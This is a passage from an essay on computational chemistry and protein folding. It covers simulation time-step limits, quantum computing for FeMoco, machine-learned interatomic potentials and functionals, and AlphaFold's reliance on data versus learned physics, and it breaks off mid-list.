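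Liquid water is much harder to calculate, because its properties come from weak attractions between enormous numbers of molecules. Soohaeng Yoo, Xiao Cheng Zeng and Sotiris Xantheas found in 2009 that with PBE, the functional without fitted numbers, ice melts at about 417 kelvin, or 144 °C. A later model, MB-pol, is based almost entirely on coupled cluster calculations for groups of two and three water molecules, and its melting point is about ten degrees too low. So a reasoner who had never seen water could probably work out that it freezes, and at roughly what temperature, but would need the better method. With only PBE, the reasoner would wrongly expect water to be solid at room temperature.

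These successes count against Laughlin and Pines's view that approximate methods fail where experiments are lacking. But most of the good predictions concern molecules that a person chose beforehand.

### The time-step barrier

Each energy calculation covers only one arrangement of atoms. To simulate how the atoms move, a program calculates the force on each one, moves them all a tiny distance, and repeats. The bond between oxygen and hydrogen vibrates about once every nine femtoseconds, so each step can cover only about one femtosecond. Some proteins take about a millisecond to fold, which requires about 10¹² steps to simulate.

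Adding processors lets a program simulate more atoms, since each processor can take a share. It helps much less with simulating longer periods, because each step starts from the positions that the previous step produced. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Game changing quantum chemistry calculations on Frontier earn Gordon Bell Prize* (2024) reports that each step took one to five seconds to compute for proteins with thousands of electrons, using MP2. At that speed, simulating a picosecond (1,000 steps) takes 17 to 83 minutes, and simulating a millisecond takes 32,000 to 160,000 years.

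Computing the forces faster shortens the simulation but doesn't remove the problem. *Pushing the limit of molecular dynamics with ab initio accuracy*, a 2020 paper, reports a simulation of 127 million copper atoms that used a machine-learned approximation to density functional theory and covered at most 2.5 nanoseconds a day. At that rate, a millisecond would take about 1,100 years. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes, and a computer that needed only a thousandth of a second to simulate each femtosecond would take 38 million years to simulate one division.

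Chemists can often calculate how fast a reaction goes without simulating it step by step. Transition state theory, which dates from 1935, gives the rate as (*kT*/*h*)e^(−*G*/*RT*), where *k*, *h* and *R* are constants of nature, *T* is the temperature and *G* is the height of the energy barrier, including the effects of heat and disorder. At room temperature *kT*/*h* is about 6 × 10¹² per second, so with a barrier of 20 kcal/mol a molecule reacts after about 70 seconds on average. A simulation would need about 7 × 10¹⁶ steps of one femtosecond to cover that time, whereas the formula needs only the energies of the starting arrangement, the top of the barrier and some arrangements close to them.

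This is a good example of what Wolfram calls a pocket of reducibility. It has two drawbacks. An error of 1.4 kcal/mol in the barrier changes the predicted time from 70 seconds to 7 seconds or 12 minutes. The chemist also has to know which reaction to look at, while a long enough simulation would show whichever reactions happened. A computer can search for all the likely reactions of a few small molecules, but not for those of a whole warm pond.

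### The largest calculations so far

The Gordon Bell Prize, an annual supercomputing award, gives a fair idea of the limits. The 2024 winning team, led by Giuseppe Barca of the University of Melbourne, used 9,400 nodes of the Frontier supercomputer. They studied proteins and organic molecules with hundreds of thousands of atoms, and their largest system had more than two million electrons. They split each system into fragments and applied MP2 to the fragments.

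Density functional theory calculations have reached much larger systems. In *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that ordinary programs routinely handle only about 1,000 atoms, because the computation grows as *N*³. They reached 200 million silicon atoms on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The previous record, from 2024, was 10 million.

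The method relies on the "nearsightedness" of electrons. Electrons at one point in a material hardly respond to details far away, because the influence of those details falls off exponentially with distance. The program therefore cuts the material into blocks, solves each block together with a surrounding buffer, and keeps only the result for the middle. Doubling the material doubles the number of blocks, so it only doubles the work. This locality, which a general quantum state lacks, is a large part of why real chemistry is easier to calculate than the exponential wall suggests.

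| Calculation | Machine | Size | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins and organic molecules, 2024 | Frontier | over 2 million electrons | 1 to 5 seconds per step for smaller proteins |
| Silicon crystal, 2026 | LineShine | 200 million atoms | none, one fixed arrangement |
| Battery interface, 2026 | LineShine | 11 million atoms | none, one fixed arrangement |

The battery is a better test than the silicon crystal, which repeats the same pattern throughout. Xu and colleagues calculated how lithium metal reacts with a solid electrolyte in a region 57 by 44 by 90 nanometres, and their results agreed with X-ray measurements. They simulated the motion of the atoms with a machine-learned model and used density functional theory, which takes more computation, only to calculate the state of the electrons in the resulting arrangement.

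Programs can reach similar sizes with cruder methods. *Breaking the Exascale Barrier for the Electronic Structure Problem* (2022) reports a run with 83 million atoms of coronavirus spike protein in water, but Xu and colleagues class the method behind runs of this kind as semi-empirical and less accurate. A bacterium has roughly 10¹¹ atoms, 500 times as many as the silicon record. Size is therefore no longer the main obstacle to a first-principles picture of a cell at one instant. Two other problems remain, which are following the cell for 20 minutes and knowing where its atoms should be at the start.

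### Would quantum computers remove the barrier?

A quantum computer avoids the exponential growth in storage. The usual FeMoco model, with 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, fits into 152 quantum bits, or qubits. Finding the ground state is harder. The standard algorithm, quantum phase estimation, measures the energy of a state the user prepares, and the probability that it returns the ground-state energy equals the weight of the true ground state in that prepared state.

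This weight can be tiny. If a molecule has 100 separate parts and the prepared state has a weight of 0.9 in each, the total weight is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, and the user has to repeat the calculation about 38,000 times. Lee and colleagues found a weight of about 10⁻⁷ for FeMoco when they prepared the simplest kind of state, which means roughly ten million repetitions.

A better starting state would solve the problem, and an ordinary computer could help to find one. But Lee and colleagues argue that this makes an exponential advantage harder to achieve, because if ordinary methods can find a state close enough to the true one, they can probably find the energy too. They also gathered examples from across chemistry in which the amount of computation that ordinary methods needed did not grow exponentially. They concluded that evidence for an exponential advantage "has yet to be found" for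 ground-state energies, but left room for smaller advantages.

Later work on FeMoco fits their argument well. The molecule had been the standard example of a problem for quantum computers, and one earlier estimate put the error of an ordinary calculation at about 63 kcal/mol. Zhai and colleagues noticed that the difficulty lay in choosing among many fairly simple states. The iron atoms' spins can point up or down in 35 relevant patterns, each with 18 ways to distribute the charge and 125 ways to place the extra electrons, which makes 78,750 starting points. They ranked these with methods that need little computation, then applied more accurate methods to the best ones. The energy they calculated has an estimated uncertainty of 1.25 kcal/mol. The search also gave them a starting state good enough for a quantum computer to need only a few repetitions.

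A 2025 estimate put the calculation at 8.6 hours on a quantum computer. According to Eurasia Review's *Seven Iron Atoms And The Real Test Of Quantum Advantage* (2026), that assumes a machine with about 4.5 million physical qubits, which nobody has built. The same article reports that a Chinese team led by Honghui Shang, which won the 2026 Gordon Bell Prize, calculated the energy in 105 minutes on 1,280 nodes of LineShine. The comparison somewhat favors classical computers, because Zhai and colleagues had to extrapolate to get their result. They estimate that one of their methods would need almost 23 hours on the whole of Frontier, at its theoretical top speed, to reach the same accuracy without extrapolating.

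Shang's team also compared three proposed structures for the stage at which nitrogen attaches to the cluster. They found the lowest energy for one that involves the iron atom Fe6, a prediction that experimenters can now test. However, both groups studied a simplified model, and Zhai and colleagues found at least two spin patterns too close in energy to tell which is lower.

Today's quantum computers contribute to chemistry only alongside ordinary ones. Cleveland Clinic (2026) announced that its researchers, with colleagues from RIKEN and IBM, had modelled a protein of 12,635 atoms, which they call the largest known to have involved quantum computers. The project also used three supercomputers, according to The Quantum Insider's *Cleveland Clinic, RIKEN and IBM Team Advance to Finals* (2026). *Transformer refined quantum sampling for strongly correlated electronic structure* (2026) uses quantum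 hardware to pick out arrangements of electrons that are likely to matter, then a neural network to refine the answer for another iron cluster in nitrogenase, which takes about 7,200 hours of graphics-processor time. Shang's team used the same neural network, QiankunNet, without the quantum hardware.

Because of Lloyd's simulation method, the case for using quantum computers is stronger for simulating molecular motion than for finding ground states. But because of the no-fast-forwarding theorem, simulating a millisecond of a molecule's motion would in general still take a quantum computer about a billion times as much computation as simulating a picosecond.

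## Machine-learned shortcuts in chemistry and the data they need

Chemists can train a neural network to imitate a quantum calculation and get nearly the same answer in a tiny fraction of the time. An optimist can cite these networks as evidence that intelligence finds shortcuts through calculations that look unavoidable. A sceptic can reply that the shortcut depends on data from millions of the slow calculations, which someone had to do first. If the sceptic is right, a reasoner could use such shortcuts only for kinds of matter whose properties it had already calculated or measured.

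### How a learned potential works

At each step of a simulation, density functional theory finds the forces on the atoms by working out the state of the electrons. A learned interatomic potential leaves the electrons out. Chemists build one as follows:

1. Choose many arrangements of atoms and calculate the energy and forces of each, usually with density functional theory.
2. Describe each atom's surroundings by the types and positions of its neighbours within a few ångströms (an ångström is 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom).
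3. Train a network to give each atom an energy based on its surroundings. Adjust the network until the atoms' energies add up to the calculated totals, and until the slope of the energy matches the calculated forces.
4. Run a simulation in which the network supplies the forces.

Because the total energy is a sum over atoms, a network trained on small groups of atoms can handle much larger ones. *Self-learning Monte Carlo method with Behler-Parrinello neural networks* (2018) describes this as "patching" together energy surfaces from small systems. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. The method relies on the nearsightedness of electrons, which also made the 200-million-atom silicon calculation possible.

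Jörg Behler and Michele Parrinello introduced this design in 2007 and tested it on silicon. Earlier learned potentials, which date from 1995, worked only for systems as small as single molecules. According to *An Ontology for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), Behler and Parrinello trained their network on silicon's ordinary crystal, its high-pressure forms and the liquid. To extend the training data, they ran simulations with the network, recalculated typical arrangements with density functional theory, and added those for which the network's error was unusually large.

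### Half a billion arrangements of atoms

Researchers now do this on a far larger scale. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 140 million density functional calculations that a team led by Meta ran on molecules of up to 350 atoms, covering the first 83 elements. The calculations took 6.6 billion core-hours, or about 45 each. A single processor core would have needed about 750,000 years.

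Meta's researchers trained a family of models called UMA on OMol25 and four other datasets, which cover materials, catalysts, molecular crystals and carbon capture. *UMA* (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025) reports that the combined data contain nearly 500 million arrangements of atoms and that training took roughly 10²² operations. Producing OMol25 alone took about 2.4 × 10²³ operations, more than 20 times as many, assuming a modest 10¹⁰ operations a second per core.

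Once trained, a UMA model does in less than a second a calculation that takes hours with density functional theory. A small version from March 2026, UMA-S-1.2, simulates 1,000 atoms at 24 steps a second on one graphics processor. At one femtosecond per step, simulating a nanosecond takes a million steps, or about 12 hours. If density functional theory needed an hour for each step, the same simulation would take 114 years. But simulating a millisecond with UMA-S-1.2 would still take about 1,300 years on that processor.

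They are also accurate. On molecules whose chemical formulas were absent from the training data, energies predicted by UMA-S-1.2 differ from density functional theory values by 1.07 kcal/mol on average, close to chemical accuracy. However, this measures agreement with density functional theory, which has errors of its own.

### Outside the training range

Levine and colleagues held back several kinds of chemistry from training to test the models on them. For example, they left out every protein structure that contains a metal, although the training data included metals in other molecules. The table gives average errors in kcal/mol for UMA-S-1.2 and the larger UMA-M-1.1.

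| Test | UMA-M-1.1 | UMA-S-1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules with new chemical formulas | 1.38 | 1.07 |
| Proteins containing metals | 1.27 | 1.82 |
| Held-out chemical reactions | 1.77 | 2.20 |
| Metal complexes from real crystals | 2.09 | 2.78 |
| Energy to add or remove an electron | 3.15 | 4.08 |
| Energy gap between spin states | 7.73 | 5.69 |

The models did reasonably well on the metal-containing proteins, so some of what they had learned about metals carried over. They did much worse at comparing the same atoms with different numbers of electrons or different spin arrangements. Making the models larger reduced the errors on electron gain and loss by nearly half but the spin errors by only about a quarter, and Levine and colleagues conclude that these tasks need more than larger models.

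Some failures come from the models' design. In the small and medium UMA models, atoms exchange information directly only if they are within 6 ångströms of each other, so a molecule 7 ångströms from a metal surface does not interact with it. UMA also stores a separate set of numbers for each electric charge, which Wood and colleagues say limits its ability to handle charges absent from its training data. The OMol25 dataset contains none of the radioactive elements beyond bismuth. The Schrödinger equation has none of these limits, since a chemist can enter any charge or nucleus.

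A small average error also does not guarantee a usable simulation. *UniFFBench* (2025) compares learned potentials with experimental measurements. The models' speeds differed by a factor of only four, but by a factor of more than 53 after accounting for simulations that failed to finish.

### A learned formula for the electrons

Another approach keeps density functional theory and learns only its unknown term, the exchange-correlation energy. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe Microsoft's version, a functional called Skala, in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*. They trained its current release on about 400,000 energy differences, most of which they calculated themselves to the accuracy of the coupled cluster method CCSD(T). The network has only 385,217 adjustable numbers.

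Skala has a weighted average error of 2.8 kcal/mol on GMTKN55, a standard collection of 55 sets of chemical problems, compared with 3.23 for ωB97M-V, the functional that Levine and colleagues used for OMol25. Functionals as accurate as ωB97M-V usually need an extra calculation like the one in Hartree–Fock. In Luise and colleagues' timings, two functionals of this type took three to six times as long as Skala to evaluate the exchange-correlation term. A 2026 functional by Artur Wodyński and Martin Kaupp that includes a neural network has a lower error, 2.47, but its training data included parts of GMTKN55. Luise and colleagues removed from Skala's training data every molecule of more than two atoms that also appears in GMTKN55.

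Their experiments with Skala help separate the effect of the network's design from that of its training data. One part of the network lets distant points in a molecule influence each other. When the team removed this part and trained on the same data, the error roughly doubled, so a better design can substitute for a great deal of data. But Skala also improved each time they added new kinds of chemistry to the training data. At first its predicted molecular shapes were mediocre, because it had been trained mostly on molecules at rest or on the way to reacting. The team had to calculate about 20,000 slightly distorted molecules to correct this.

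Training on more data also made Skala follow a physical rule that nobody had built in. Electrons move faster in order to avoid each other, so the resulting change in their kinetic energy must be positive. Skala mostly violated this rule when trained only on the energies needed to pull molecules apart into atoms, but satisfied it after training on the full dataset. It remains weakest on molecules for which coupled cluster is itself unreliable, because few accurate energies are available there for training.

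### Training on the equation itself

A third kind of network represents the wavefunction and is trained to lower its average energy, so it needs no calculated energies as training data. This works because of the variational principle, a property of the Schrödinger equation. No trial wavefunction can have an average energy below the true ground-state energy, so a lower energy is always closer to the true value.

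For example, suppose we guess that the hydrogen atom's wavefunction falls off with distance *r* from the nucleus as e^(−*ar*), without knowing the number *a*. In the units chemists use, the average energy is *a*²/2 − *a*. If *a* is 0.8 or 1.2, this gives −0.48. The lowest value is −0.50, at *a* = 1, which is the exact answer. We can find it by adjusting *a* until the energy stops falling, without measuring hydrogen.

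The method also provides a way to check its accuracy. For this guess, the energy calculated at a single point is −*a*²/2 + (*a* − 1)/*r*. This varies from place to place unless *a* has the correct value of 1, in which case the energy is −0.50 everywhere. For a molecule, the computer samples many positions of the electrons, calculates the energy at each, and adjusts the network to lower the average. The spread of the values indicates how far the network is from an exact solution.

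FermiNet, from DeepMind and Imperial College London, showed in 2020 that this can be extremely accurate for small molecules. Its successors have reached larger ones:

| Network | Electrons in the largest molecule |
|---|---|
| FermiNet, 2020 | 30 |
| Typical limit before 2025 | about 80 |
| Orbformer, 2025 | 106 |
| FiRE, 2025 | 180 |

Scherbela, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate Ab-initio Neural-network Solutions to Large-Scale Electronic Structure Problems*, developed FiRE, in which each electron responds in detail only to nearby electrons. They used it to find where a proton attaches to an iron–sulphur complex, a simplified model of the chemistry in nitrogenase. FiRE's energies were within about 0.8 kcal/mol of the best earlier estimate, which combined several computationally demanding corrections, while CCSD(T) alone differed from that estimate by about 1.5 kcal/mol. The complex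 has 180 electrons, but FiRE models fewer individually because it replaces the innermost ones with an average effect.

Most such networks still handle only tens of electrons, according to *A Survey of Neural Network Variational Monte Carlo* (2026). The time per FiRE training step grows roughly as the number of electrons to the power 2.3. A protein of about 300 amino acids has roughly 18,000 electrons, 100 times as many as the iron–sulphur complex, so each step would take about 40,000 times as long.

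Researchers are trying to avoid training a new model from scratch for every molecule. Foster, Schätzle and colleagues (2025), in *An ab initio foundation model of wavefunctions*, trained Orbformer on 22,350 arrangements of small molecules, then briefly continued the training on each new molecule. The earlier training saved more work on familiar molecules than on unfamiliar ones. With it, Orbformer reached chemical accuracy 16 times faster for ethane, which was in the training set, and six times faster for 1-propanol, which is somewhat larger than anything in it. For the much larger amino acid alanine, it reached an error of 5 kcal/mol eight times faster, but 1 kcal/mol only about 10% faster.

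A learned potential can give a wrong answer on unfamiliar chemistry with no warning. On a new kind of molecule, Orbformer loses its shortcut and needs the long calculation, but it uses the Schrödinger equation to keep correcting its answer. Its training set therefore mainly affects how quickly it reaches an answer.

Without explicit instruction, Orbformer also assigned exactly two tightly localised electron patterns to each carbon atom, matching the two inner electrons that chemists recognise in carbon. This resembles the kind of abstraction that optimists expect a reasoner to find from the laws alone, although Foster and colleagues had designed the network to prefer localised patterns because they knew that much of chemistry is local. The patterns were also less distinct when they skipped the earlier training.

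### Calculated data and measured data

Anyone who knows the laws can in principle produce the energies that these networks learn from. The energies in OMol25 follow from the equations, the approximations and the list of molecules, so storing them saves computation but adds no information. This weakens the sceptic's objection, because a superintelligence could produce its own dataset without a laboratory. It could calculate the energies of the smallest molecules with neural wavefunctions, train a functional like Skala on the results, and use that functional to train a potential for large systems. Luise and colleagues describe a similar sequence, starting from coupled cluster.

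Levine and colleagues calculated the energy of each arrangement of atoms, but most of the arrangements depended on what people had learned by studying living things and working in laboratories. For the biological samples, they cut pieces out of proteins, DNA and RNA in the Protein Data Bank, which *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) describes as holding more than 200,000 experimentally determined structures. They fitted drug-like molecules from three other databases into the proteins. A program assembled the metal complexes at random, but the parts came from a list of molecules that chemists had used in experiments.

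A reasoner without this knowledge would have to choose training molecules from an enormous number of possibilities. By one common estimate, 10⁶⁰ drug-sized molecules are possible, while OMol25 covers about 83 million molecular systems. Even Orbformer, which needs no energies, needs one outside input, "the choice of molecular training distribution". Biologists could not have calculated AlphaFold's training set, which consists of protein shapes that took decades to measure.

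The reasoner could choose molecules at random. GMTKN55 includes a set of artificial molecules that no chemist would think of making. Skala's average error on them is 2.57 kcal/mol, compared with 14.5 for the best of the seven older functionals tested. This shows that useful training data need not come from nature, but not that Skala can handle every kind of strange molecule, because its training data included others of this sort. The reasoner could also copy Behler and Parrinello's loop by simulating simple mixtures, recalculating whatever the network got wrong, and continuing from there. That would lead it to molecules that form within the time it can simulate, but not to an enzyme that took evolution a billion years to produce.

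### Results that would favour each view

The most direct test would be to train a potential like UMA only on arrangements of atoms that a program had generated from the list of elements, without using databases of proteins, drugs or known compounds, and then test it on real biological molecules. If it did about as well as UMA, the knowledge of biology in OMol25 would be convenient but not necessary, and optimists would have a strong case. If its errors were many times larger, that knowledge would be contributing something that calculation had not replaced.

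Nobody seems to have run this test at a comparable scale. The closest is OMol25's test on real crystals, because most of the metal complexes in its training set were assembled at random. UMA-S-1.2's error on that test was 2.6 times its error on new formulas, but its predictions were still useful.

It would also help to know whether errors fall because of more data or better model design. Levine and colleagues trained the same models on about 4 million calculations and on the full set, which is some 35 times as large. On new formulas the larger set cut the error by between a third and a half, a modest improvement for so much more computation. Changing the model sometimes helped more. For molecules pulled far apart, UMA-S-1.2 has an error of 0.74 kcal/mol, compared with 4.49 for the previous version and 9.70 for another model trained on the same release of OMol25. Better design probably explains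 most of that gain. A sceptic would need to show that such improvements eventually stop, and that beyond some point errors in unfamiliar chemistry fall only when someone calculates or measures more of it.

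## Protein folding as a test of derivation from physics

Protein folding is a well-documented case of the same dispute between calculation and data. For half a century, scientists tried to calculate a protein's shape from its chemical formula. In 2020 a neural network from DeepMind predicted protein shapes in a blind test, and for most of the proteins it came close to the accuracy of laboratory measurement. The network had learned from a great deal of biological data, so both optimists and sceptics about derivation from physics cite it.

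### From sequence to shape

A protein's sequence is the order in which the 20 kinds of amino acid occur along its chain. The chemist Christian Anfinsen found that the sequence can be enough to determine the folded shape. His Nobel lecture, *Principles that Govern the Folding of Protein Chains* (1973), describes experiments with ribonuclease, an enzyme of 124 amino acids. Eight of them are cysteines, which link up in four pairs through their sulphur atoms. The first can pair with any of seven others, the next with any of five, and the next with any of three, which makes 7 × 5 × 3 = 105 possible pairings. Only one of these occurs in the working enzyme.

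Anfinsen's group broke the links, unfolded the chain in concentrated urea, and let the links form again with the urea still present. This produced a mixture of wrong pairings with about 1% of the normal activity. The group then removed the urea and added a small amount of a chemical that lets the links break and re-form. The mixture gradually turned into a product they could not distinguish from natural ribonuclease. No living cell guided the chain, so the information about its shape had to be in the sequence.

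Anfinsen concluded that a protein's natural shape is the one with the lowest free energy (energy adjusted for the effects of heat and disorder) in the conditions where the protein normally works. This makes folding a well-defined problem in physics. But insulin is an exception. The body makes it as a longer chain, which folds, forms internal chemical links and then loses a segment from the middle. An enzyme that reshuffles such links randomized them in finished insulin. Someone who had only the finished molecule's sequence would therefore be missing information about the longer chain.

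### Levinthal's paradox

In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein could not find its shape by trying all the possibilities. *Levinthal's paradox* (Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi, 1992) gives the usual version of his estimate. A chain of 101 amino acids is joined by 100 bonds. If each bond has three possible settings, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰ arrangements, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. At 10¹³ arrangements a second, trying them all would take more than 10²⁷ years, whereas real proteins fold in seconds or less.

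Levinthal concluded that proteins do not search at random. Zwanzig and colleagues showed how little guidance they need. In their model, each bond is either correct or incorrect and flips between the two independently of the others. An incorrect setting costs an extra energy *U*. The average time to reach the fully correct shape is approximately

τ = (1 + *K*)ᴺ / (*Nk*₀), with *K* = 2e^(−*U*/*kT*)

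where *N* is the number of bonds, *k*₀ is the rate at which a correct bond goes wrong, and *kT* is the typical energy of heat motion, about 0.59 kcal/mol at room temperature. If *U* is zero, *K* is 2 and the formula contains Levinthal's 3¹⁰⁰. With 100 bonds, and a billion corrections a second for each incorrect bond, it gives these times:

| Energy cost of an incorrect bond | Average time to fold |
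|---|---|
| 0 | 8 × 10²⁸ years |
| 1 *kT* | 400,000 years |
| 2 *kT* | 1 second |
| 3 *kT* | about 1.5 microseconds |

The first figure is larger than Levinthal's because this model tries fewer arrangements per second. An energy penalty of 2 *kT*, about 1.2 kcal/mol, shortens the search by a factor of more than 10³⁶. That penalty is close to the error that chemists call chemical accuracy.

The model assumes that every bond prefers its correct setting regardless of the rest of the chain. A real protein has to produce this preference even though the best setting for one part of the chain usually depends on the others.

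### Why natural proteins fold

The physicists Joseph Bryngelson and Peter Wolynes compared a protein to a spin glass, a magnetic material in which some pairs of atoms are always in conflict. Most chains of amino acids have similar conflicts. *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* gives the example of two water-avoiding amino acids far apart on the chain. Bringing them together also brings together their neighbours, which are often a bad match.

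Bryngelson and Wolynes (1987), in *Spin glasses and the statistical mechanics of protein folding*, observed that the parts of successfully folded proteins have relatively few conflicts of this kind, and that the local coils and sheets fit the way the whole chain packs together. They called this the principle of minimal frustration. In their model, a chain with few enough conflicts folds correctly, while other chains can freeze into one of many wrong shapes, whose number grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

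*Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* compares Levinthal's picture of folding to a flat golf course with a single hole, which a ball rolling at random would hardly ever find. The energy landscape of a minimally frustrated protein is more like a funnel. Shapes that resemble the final one tend to have lower energy, so the chain moves towards the final shape from almost any starting point, by many different routes.

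Most random sequences lack such a funnel. Plotkin and Wolynes (2003) explain that the lowest-energy shape of a typical random chain becomes stable only at temperatures so low that the chain also gets stuck in several other shapes. Natural proteins are the exceptions that selection has kept, so we can infer little about them from the NP-hardness of lattice folding.

A reasoner could work out from physics and natural selection that any life built on folding chains would use easily folded ones. It could then infer that a shortcut exists, but not which chains a particular planet's organisms use.

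### Folding proteins by simulation

Simulating a chain's path down its funnel takes a very long calculation because each step covers only a few femtoseconds. D. E. Shaw Research, a company in New York, built special-purpose computers called Anton for this work. *Combined approaches from physics, statistics, and computer science* reports that the first machine was at least ten times as fast as conventional computers.

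Anton uses a force field, a set of formulas that treat atoms as charged balls and the bonds between them as springs, instead of solving the Schrödinger equation. In *How fast-folding proteins fold*, Lindorff-Larsen, Piana and colleagues (2011) used a single force field to simulate 12 proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids for 100 microseconds to 1 millisecond each. The chains folded and unfolded repeatedly, though the simulations were given no information about their final shapes. For eight of the 12, the backbone in the most common simulated shape was on average within 2 ångströms of the measured one. The other four were off by 3 to 5 ångströms.

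*Native contacts determine protein folding mechanisms in atomistic simulations* (Best, Hummer and Eaton, 2013) found that the contacts present in a protein's final shape largely determine how it folds in these simulations. The funnel picture of folding predicts this, and the force field had no funnel built into it. This is the best evidence that a protein's shape could be derived from its sequence using physics.

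But the calculation was not strictly from first principles. Shaw's group had adjusted the force field, CHARMM22*, to agree with quantum calculations and with measurements on short chains of amino acids, though not with the shapes of the 12 proteins. Small errors matter because a folded protein is typically only 5 to 15 kcal/mol more stable than the unfolded chain. In a chain of 100 amino acids, an error of 0.1 kcal/mol for each could add up to 10 kcal/mol and make the wrong shape look best. *Systematic Validation of Protein Force Fields against Experimental Data* therefore treats folding as a very demanding test of a force field, especially when the same one has to fold very different types of protein.

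CHARMM22* failed part of this test because it did not keep the natural form of one small protein, the engrailed homeodomain, in its measured shape. *Folding of Fourteen Small Proteins with a Residue Specific Force Field* (2014) reports better results with a different force field, which its developers had fitted to the shapes that each kind of amino acid takes in measured protein structures. So one way to improve a force field was to add more data from biology.

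The 12 proteins were also among the fastest to fold. According to *Life in Phases*, measured folding times range from microseconds to hours. If a machine simulated 100 microseconds a day, it would need about 1,600 years to simulate a protein that folds in a minute.

In 2025 a Microsoft team published BioEmu, a neural network trained on more than 200 milliseconds of simulated protein motion and on measured protein shapes and stabilities. It produces thousands of likely shapes of a protein in an hour on one graphics processor, and it predicts stability with errors of about 1 kcal/mol. It replaces a long simulation with a quick calculation, but this speed depends on the many long simulations and laboratory measurements used to train it.

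### CASP and AlphaFold

According to *Starting at Go*, it was becoming clear by around 2010 that physics alone would not reach atomic accuracy without a revolutionary advance such as quantum computing, and researchers turned to evolution for clues. Two amino acids that are far apart on the chain may touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes one of them larger, the protein may no longer fit together until another mutation makes the other smaller. Over millions of years, the two positions therefore tend to change together. Researchers can find such pairs by comparing the same protein in hundreds of species, and infer which parts of the chain touch without calculating any forces.

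Since 1994, researchers have tested prediction methods every two years in a contest called CASP. The organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in 2020. John Jumper, who led the work, had earlier co-written one of the Anton papers, *Atomic-Level Characterization of the Structural Dynamics of Proteins* (Shaw, Maragakis and colleagues, 2010).

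Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe how the network works:

1. A program searches databases for sequences related to the target and lines them up, so that each column shows what different organisms have at the same position.
2. The network builds a second table with an entry for every pair of positions in the chain. Over 48 rounds, it uses each table to update the other.
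3. It also checks the pairs in threes. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C cannot be more than 11 apart.
4. A final stage places all the amino acids at a single point, with no chain holding them together, and moves and turns each one into position.
5. The network feeds its answer back in as a starting point and repeats the process.

AlphaFold's typical error along the backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. CASP also scores predictions from 0 to 100 by how much of the chain lies close to its measured position. AlphaFold averaged 88, according to *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021), Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped assess the contest, write that AlphaFold's models were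 often essentially indistinguishable from experimental ones. A prediction for a chain of 384 amino acids takes about a minute on one graphics processor.

AlphaFold relies on known protein structures and on the sequences of related proteins. By 2020, the Protein Data Bank held about 170,000 structures of around 100,000 different proteins. Each structure had taken months or years of laboratory work, and AlphaFold trained on those released by April 2018. One of the sequence databases it used contains 2.2 billion sequences in about 66 million families. AlphaFold's accuracy drops substantially when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences for a protein, but hardly improves beyond about 100. Jumper and colleagues suspect that the network needs the related sequences to find roughly the right shape, but relies on them much less to refine it.

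Jumper and colleagues built some geometry and physics into AlphaFold's design, and its predicted structures have correct hydrogen bonds without an explicit formula for them. But AlphaFold does not calculate what a chain would do by itself. Some proteins fold only around a haem group, the iron-containing ring that carries oxygen in blood. AlphaFold can predict their shapes correctly even when its input doesn't include the haem, because it produces the shape most likely to appear in the databank. A correct simulation of the chain without the haem would leave it unfolded.

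Later systems also predict how proteins bind to other molecules. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, relies less on related sequences than AlphaFold 2 does. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold 3 places small molecules within 2 ångströms of their measured positions 80.5% of the time on a standard test, or 93.2% when the user specifies where on the protein to look. A traditional docking program based on physics succeeds about 60% of the time even with that help. Some researchers worry that the standard tests contain molecules too similar to the training data.

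### Did the networks learn physics?

In 2022 James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov tested whether AlphaFold could judge a protein's shape without evolutionary information. They gave it the protein's sequence and a candidate shape, but no related sequences, and used its confidence to score the candidate. These scores ranked candidates better than earlier methods did. *Protein Language Models and Structure Prediction* (2022) reports their conclusion that AlphaFold had learned a highly accurate energy function and used evolutionary information to find a low-energy shape. On this account, the network uses related sequences to narrow its search, then uses something like physics to find the shape. This fits the finding that extra related sequences stop helping after about 100.

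But a network can rank shapes well without representing the forces that produce them. Also in 2022, Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane compared the intermediate shapes that AlphaFold and seven other programs pass through with experimental data on how proteins fold. The programs' routes predicted the type of folding less well than a trivial rule based on features such as chain length, and they did not correlate with measured folding rates. This is weaker evidence against the programs having learned physics than it may appear, because a method can find the lowest-energy shape without following the route that a real molecule takes.

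Proteins with two stable shapes are a harder test. Lymphotactin, a human signalling protein, switches between two unrelated folds. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (2024) discusses such proteins, for which AlphaFold usually predicts only one shape. A network that had learned the full energy landscape should predict both shapes.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tried to fool four newer systems, including AlphaFold 3. They started with an enzyme called CDK2, which binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. All four systems predicted correctly where the ATP goes. Masters and colleagues then altered the sequence to destroy the binding site:

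- They replaced every amino acid in the site with glycine, the smallest one, which removed the positive charges that hold the negatively charged ATP. All four systems still put the ATP in the same place.
- They replaced them all with phenylalanine, which is bulky and should fill the pocket completely. Two systems kept the ATP entirely inside the site, and some predictions had atoms overlapping.
- They replaced each one with an amino acid of very different properties. The ATP still stayed in the original site.

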